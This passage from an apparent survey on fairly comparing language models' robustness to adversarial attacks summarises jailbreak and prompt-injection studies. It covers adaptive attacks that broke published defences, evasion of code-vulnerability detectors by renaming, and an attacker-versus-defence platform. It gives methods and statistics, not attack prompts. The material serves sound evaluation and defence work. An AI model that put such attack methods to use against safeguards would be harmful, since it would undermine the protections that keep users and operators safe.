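Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias across 18 older language models. They filtered existing questions instead of evolving new ones. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and discarded the questions the classifiers reliably got right. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

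The filtered sets were harder for almost all the models. On one textual entailment dataset, most models answered 80% to 90% of the full set correctly. On the subset filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

But the ranking depended on which model filtered the questions. When the filter used the same pre-trained model that was being evaluated, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. The bias in evolved tests is probably at least as large, because an evolutionary search can keep editing a test towards one model's weaknesses, while a filter can only choose among existing questions.

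Some of the reordering was noise, because the models' scores had bunched between 35% and 45% and a few answers could move a model several places. The surviving questions were also the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most, so the comparison used the least reliable labels. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test set's difficulty by the model used to build it.

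### Separate searches, transfer tables and held-out attackers

One remedy is to run a separate search on each model with the same budget and compare the results. This treats the models alike and measures how easily one kind of attacker can make each fail. In the example, it gives 60% for A and 55% for B.

With this design, a low success rate may mean that the search got stuck, not that the model is robust. For example, in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) used a gradient-based search to attack language models that detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. With one type of edit, searching directly on a detector called CodeAstra fooled it on 17% of the vulnerabilities it had caught, while edits found by searching on a different model fooled it on 43%.

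With renaming, the direct search was much stronger, and the ranking of the detectors changed.

| Detector | Renamings found on another model | Renamings found on the detector itself |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 16.3% |
| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 43.5% |

CodeAstra looks far more robust than Llama on transferred tests, but it is far less robust when the search targets each detector directly. Transferred tests set a lower limit on how often a model can fail, and the true rate may be only slightly higher or many times higher.

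A full transfer table includes both kinds of result. It is an interaction matrix whose rows are models and whose columns are the sets of tests evolved against each model. With only two models, A and B, every column is biased against the model its tests were evolved against. Tests evolved against a third model, C, allow a neutral comparison of A and B. Suppose these tests make A fail 35% of the time and B 24%. This suggests that B is more robust, unless A and C come from the same pre-trained model, in which case A may be failing because it resembles C. The tester therefore needs several source models from different families.

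The tester can also use the table to pool the tests. Each starting input counts as a failure if any test derived from it, from any source, makes the model fail. Pooling gives every model the same tests and protects against a direct search that got stuck, but it requires the result for each input, not just the percentages.

Published figures often can't fill such a table. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses an evolutionary search that mixes small edits with paraphrases to attack language models that grade other models' answers. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time when used directly and up to 62.6% when transferred between open models. Each figure is the highest of several, and the two may come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much less effective the attacks become when transferred.

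The last design uses held-out attackers, which are search methods or human testers that played no part in training either model. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so using GPT-Red to compare it with a rival would overstate its relative robustness. Developers don't always disclose which attacks they train on, so an outside tester may have to use several attackers and check whether they all rank the models the same way.

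### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A held-out attacker that only replays stored prompts is still a weak test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best and tuned it to that defence. The four methods were gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations, and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

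One of the clearest contrasts was for two defences that change how the prompt presents the user's task and the untrusted text. A benchmark's stored attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

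*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reported similar results for models that use tools, where attacks designed for each of eight defences broke all eight. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as necessary for credible claims about the safety of language models.

These experiments are strong evidence against the original claims, but they don't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and they warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. If attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against every defence, the defences differ mainly in how much effort it takes to break them.

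Adaptive testing also makes equal treatment harder to define. Using an identical attack is unfair if the tester developed it on one of the models, but if the attacks differ, one model may face a better-designed attack. A reasonable compromise is to equalise effort by allowing the same number of trial settings and queries for each model, although human ingenuity is much harder to equalise.

### How the budget changes the result

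Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 2% chance of making model A fail and a 1% chance of making model B fail. The probability of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure per attempt.

| Attempts | A (2% per attempt) | B (1% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% |

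Suppose model A fails on 2% of attempts and model B on 1%. If attempts are independent, a tester who makes 500 on each model has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure in each, so the two look almost equally robust. Unequal budgets can hide the difference much sooner. A tester who makes 50 attempts on A and 100 on B has a 64% chance of finding a failure in A and a 63% chance in B. In an evolutionary search, later attempts build on earlier ones, so the chance of finding a failure may rise faster than this calculation predicts.

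The budget can also reverse a ranking when the chance of failure varies between requests. Suppose model G always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while model H has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, G fails on 10% of requests and H on 2%. H's failure rate exceeds G's from the sixth attempt and reaches 87% after 100 attempts, while G's stays at 10%.

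Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models choose their words. The success rate with one answer per request stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness. Requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Two models with the same success rate on one attempt can therefore differ greatly when an attacker can retry, and a tester who compares models is also comparing their sampling settings.

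A plot of attack success rate against the number of attempts shows much more than the rate at a single budget. If one model's curve stays below the other's, that model is more robust at every budget tested. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, so the tester has to decide how many attempts a real attacker could make.

Comparing two models with the same number of queries isn't always fair, because the search gets more information per query from a model that returns its confidence in each label than from one that returns only text. Using only the kinds of output that both models return makes the comparison fair, but it weakens the attack on the model that returns its confidence.

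### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Even if the new treatment's rate were higher by far more than chance could explain, this wouldn't show that the new treatment is better, because the two rates measure different things.

One argument is that two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate validly measures its quantity. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as its budget and access.

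Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search, can change what its prompts request, so searches on two models may end up with different requests. If the prompts in model A's archive request mild insults and those in model B's request working malware, equal success rates don't mean the models are equally robust. Giving both searches the same list of requests and evolving only the wording avoids this problem.

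The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published comparison of jailbreaks. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. If a model answered all ten, the attack would have a 100% success rate in that category, even though the model might have done little wrong.

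### Repeated runs, intervals and a random baseline

In the opening example, model A failed five percentage points more often than model B when a separate search targeted each model. With 100 starting inputs per model, the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 750 inputs per model. Using the same inputs for both models usually narrows the interval, since some inputs are easy or hard for both.

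This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. An evolutionary search also makes random choices, and a lucky early mutation can influence the rest of the run. The tests from one run are related, so the tester has to repeat the whole search and measure how much the results vary between runs.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, ran the same attacker against the same defence and target three times, with 30 rounds in each run. The attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of the rounds. If each round had an independent 13% chance of success, a run with no successes would occur about 1% of the time. The rounds within a run probably weren't independent, since the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds. Treating the 90 rounds as 90 separate experiments would therefore make the confidence interval for the success rate far too narrow.

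Sun and colleagues repeated their direct renaming search with three random seeds, each with its own set of example functions. The search's average success rate, with standard deviation, was 80.7% ± 9.1 against CodeAstra, 31.1% ± 11.3 against Llama and 17.6% ± 6.8 against StarCoder2. CodeAstra is clearly the least robust, but the order of Llama and StarCoder2 is much less certain.

A random baseline shows whether the search itself contributed anything. For one type of edit, Sun and colleagues replaced the optimised text with random text of the same length, and the success rate dropped from 91.5% to 13.2%. The choice of text therefore matters a great deal. But they matched the random text only by length, while a search tries many strings before it settles on one. A stricter baseline would try as many random strings as the search did and keep the best.

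The random-edit baseline should be run on every model in the comparison. If random edits make A fail 30% of the time and B 5%, much of A's weakness is to ordinary variation in its inputs, which matters even to users who are never attacked. If random edits rarely work on either model, the difference in robustness concerns only deliberate attacks. Dong and colleagues likewise treat the safety outcome and the performance of the search as separate measurements, since either can explain a success rate.

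### Complete resistance

An average over several attacks can hide a single attack that nearly always works. Sun and colleagues therefore report complete resistance, which is the share of correctly detected vulnerabilities that a model still detects under every attack variant. If R₁ to R₅ are the sets of vulnerabilities that withstand each of five variants, and D is the set that the model detected before any attack,

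complete resistance = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |D|

This applies the worst-case rule to each vulnerability separately. The table shows results for tests found on another model and then transferred, the only condition that all six detectors share. The averages weight the five variants equally.

| Detector | Detected before attack | Average success of one variant | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
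| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 73.3% | 0.6% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 54.7% | 5.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 18.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 45.9% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 19.3% | 56.0% |

Average attack success is nearly the same against StarCoder2 and GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini is more than four times as robust when measured by complete resistance. The two measures differ because one variant fooled StarCoder2 on 87% of its detections, which is enough for an attacker even though the other four variants almost never worked.

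The choice of denominator also affects the comparison. StarCoder2 and GPT-4o have nearly equal complete resistance, but StarCoder2 initially detected twice as many vulnerabilities. Of all 5,000 vulnerable functions, StarCoder2 still detects about 12% under every variant, and GPT-4o about 6%.

A detector could reach 100% complete resistance by calling every function vulnerable. GPT-5-mini wrongly flags 54% of safe functions and CodeAstra 70%, so part of their resistance may come from a tendency to flag functions whether or not they are vulnerable. A comparison of detectors should therefore include the false alarm rate alongside complete resistance, just as a comparison of chat models should include the rate of unnecessary refusals.

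Sun and colleagues ran direct searches on three models, and complete resistance fell in all three. CodeAstra's fell to 0.12%, or four of its 3,454 detections. They did not run a direct search on GPT-5-mini, so its figure of 56% may be too high, although renamings from a stronger source model raised its failure rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%. Adding variants can lower complete resistance but never raise it, so two figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of variants.

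### Separating the defence from the model behind it

Many deployed systems put a filter in front of a language model, so a low attack success rate may be due to the filter or the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung built the ACEA platform to separate these two effects. An attacker and a defence take turns on a shared target model. Both can use hints from earlier rounds, but no weights change, so this is coevolution only in the broad sense.

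The target holds planted secrets, such as fake account numbers and override codes, so the platform can distinguish a real leak from an account number the target made up. This works only for attacks that try to extract information. Attacks with other goals still need a judge.

The platform records what ended each round: the defence blocked the prompt, the defence altered the answer, the target refused by itself, or the attack succeeded. The defence rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing. The attributed defence rate counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked the prompt or altered the answer.

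In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed rate of 0.000. The defence blocked nothing, and the target itself refused all 30 attacks. A run with a different target had the same result. In a six-round test, another developer's defence blocked every attack, and both rates were 1.000.

The attributed rate can overstate a filter's contribution as well as understate it. A filter that blocks every prompt scores 1.000 even if the target would have refused them all. To measure how much harm each block prevented, the platform also generates the target's answer to the blocked prompt and scores it without delivering it.

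In these experiments, the target model affected attack success more than anything else did. The weakest defence let through no attacks when the target was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70% when it was Ministral 3B, a small open model. The platform hadn't recorded which models it used, so Shen and colleagues identified them from request logs. With Ministral as the target, attacks succeeded in 63% to 70% of rounds against the minimal defences and in none against a three-stage filter. With Gemini, the success rate was at most 3% against any defence.

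A permissive target is therefore best for comparing defences, because a strongly aligned model refuses so much that every defence appears to work. To compare models instead, a tester has to keep the filter the same or remove it. Apart from the three repeated runs, most of these figures come from single runs of 30 rounds, so even a run with no successes is compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%.

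### Families of equivalent tasks

A tester can avoid favouring any model by deciding the edits in advance. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called Evolve-CTF. The tool applies fixed types of behaviour-preserving edit, with some random details, without using any model's responses, and despite its name it does no evolutionary search.

The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must recover a secret value from a program or system. The tool turns each of 16 Python challenges into a family of 24 versions, including the original, and confirms that a known solution still works on each. Honarvar and colleagues ran 13 configurations of nine language models on every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs.

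| Version of the challenge | Share of runs that solved it |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Identifiers renamed | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions after renaming | 55.7% |
| Code scrambled with a separate obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

The models handled renaming almost perfectly, unlike the smaller classifiers that renaming attacks usually target. These results don't conflict, because the larger models could run the code and search it with tools, and the renaming tool didn't choose names to mislead any particular model. A search for the most misleading names might still find failures that random names miss.

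Honarvar and colleagues ranked the configurations by comparing them in pairs on each version of each challenge. A configuration scored 1 for solving the version more often than its opponent, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average score of 60.4% (90% interval 58.5% to 62.2%), and Mistral's Magistral came last with 39.5% (37.6% to 41.4%). From second to twelfth place, each interval overlaps the next, so the exact order is uncertain, but the second configuration clearly did better than the twelfth.

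The intervals may also be too narrow for conclusions about new challenges. All 24 versions of a challenge have the same underlying solution, so the experiment contains 16 challenges, not 384. Three of them were so easy that nearly every model solved every version, so they don't show which model is better.

The ranking also applies to only one budget, 200,000 tokens per run, and 97.9% of the failures came from reaching that limit. Few models submitted wrong answers. A larger limit might therefore change the order, particularly for models that work slowly but eventually succeed.

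### Nash averaging and its critics

The pairwise scores depend on which opponents are in the comparison. Four of the nine models took part twice, once with ordinary and once with high reasoning settings. If the two versions behave similarly, a rival that happens to beat that model is credited twice. Duplicate tests cause the same problem. In the opening example, a tester who evolves a second, nearly identical set of tests against A raises A's average failure rate to 47% and lowers B's to 35%, though neither model has changed.

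Nash averaging, which *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced, is designed to be immune to such duplicates. It treats the table as a game between a player who chooses models and one who chooses tests, and rates each model by its expected score against q*, the mixture of tests at the Nash equilibrium:

rating(s) = Σ_t q*(t) G(s, t)

Here G(s, t) is the score of model s on test t. If the game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

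When A and B are scored by the share of tests they pass, the equilibrium gives each set of tests half the weight. Both models are rated 60%, the same as their plain averages. If the tester adds a copy of the first set, the two copies split that set's half of the weight and the ratings stay at 60%. Adding a copy of a model doesn't change the other ratings either. A tester can therefore include every available test without removing duplicates.

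This tie occurs because Nash averaging gives the same rating to every model with nonzero weight in the equilibrium. The method therefore often can't separate the leading models. For the same reason, K and M both had a rating of 0.5 in the earlier example with four models and two attacks, although K had the better plain average.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* calls Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledges that the method takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may rest on a few tasks and ignore most of the data, and that a tester cannot mark some tasks as more important. Suppose a third set of tests represents everyday use, and A fails 5% of it and B fails 10%. The equilibrium gives this set no weight because the other two are harder, so a developer who cares mainly about everyday use would lose the most relevant result.

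Invalid tests are a more serious problem for evolved test sets. Under Nash averaging, as with worst-case scores, a single invalid test that every model fails gives them all a rating of 0, while a plain average would hardly change. Nash averaging is therefore safe only after somebody has checked the tests.

The method also covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) reports that an earlier extension to more players and other kinds of game doesn't guarantee immunity to duplicates, and proposes a more general rating that does. Such a rating might suit a comparison that includes attackers, models and filters as separate players, but it can't correct for a biased search or an unequal budget, because those errors are already in the table it is calculated from.

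### What a report of a comparison must state

Readers can interpret a claim that model B is more robust than model A only if the report gives enough detail to rule out other explanations for the difference. The table lists the details the report must include, with invented entries for a stronger version of the opening experiment.

| The report states | Entry for A and B |
|---|---|
| Exact systems and settings | Dated versions of both models, default sampling settings, no outside filter |
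| Access | Text output only, for both models |
| Starting inputs and permitted edits | The same 750 requests for both, with only the wording free to change |
| What counts as a failure | A written rule, with the judge's error rate measured separately for each model |
| Definition of success rate | Share of starting requests with at least one confirmed failure |
| Search method and tuning | One genetic algorithm, with 20 trial settings allowed for each model |
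| Query budget | 1,000 queries per request, with results also given at 1, 10 and 100 |
| Repetition | Five complete searches on each model, with an interval based on the variation between runs and requests |
| Baselines | Plain resampling and random edits, each with 1,000 queries per request |
| Transfer | Both models tested on both sets, and on sets evolved against three other models |
| Held-out attackers | Two attackers that neither developer used in training, as far as the tester can establish |
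| Ordinary use | Accuracy and unnecessary refusals on normal requests |
| Rule for combining results | Worst case over attackers for each request, chosen before the experiment |

If B does better in all of these entries, the tester can conclude only that B failed on fewer of these requests than A, against these attackers, with up to 1,000 queries per request. If B does better under the direct searches but A does better against the held-out attackers, the report should give both results and leave the models unranked.
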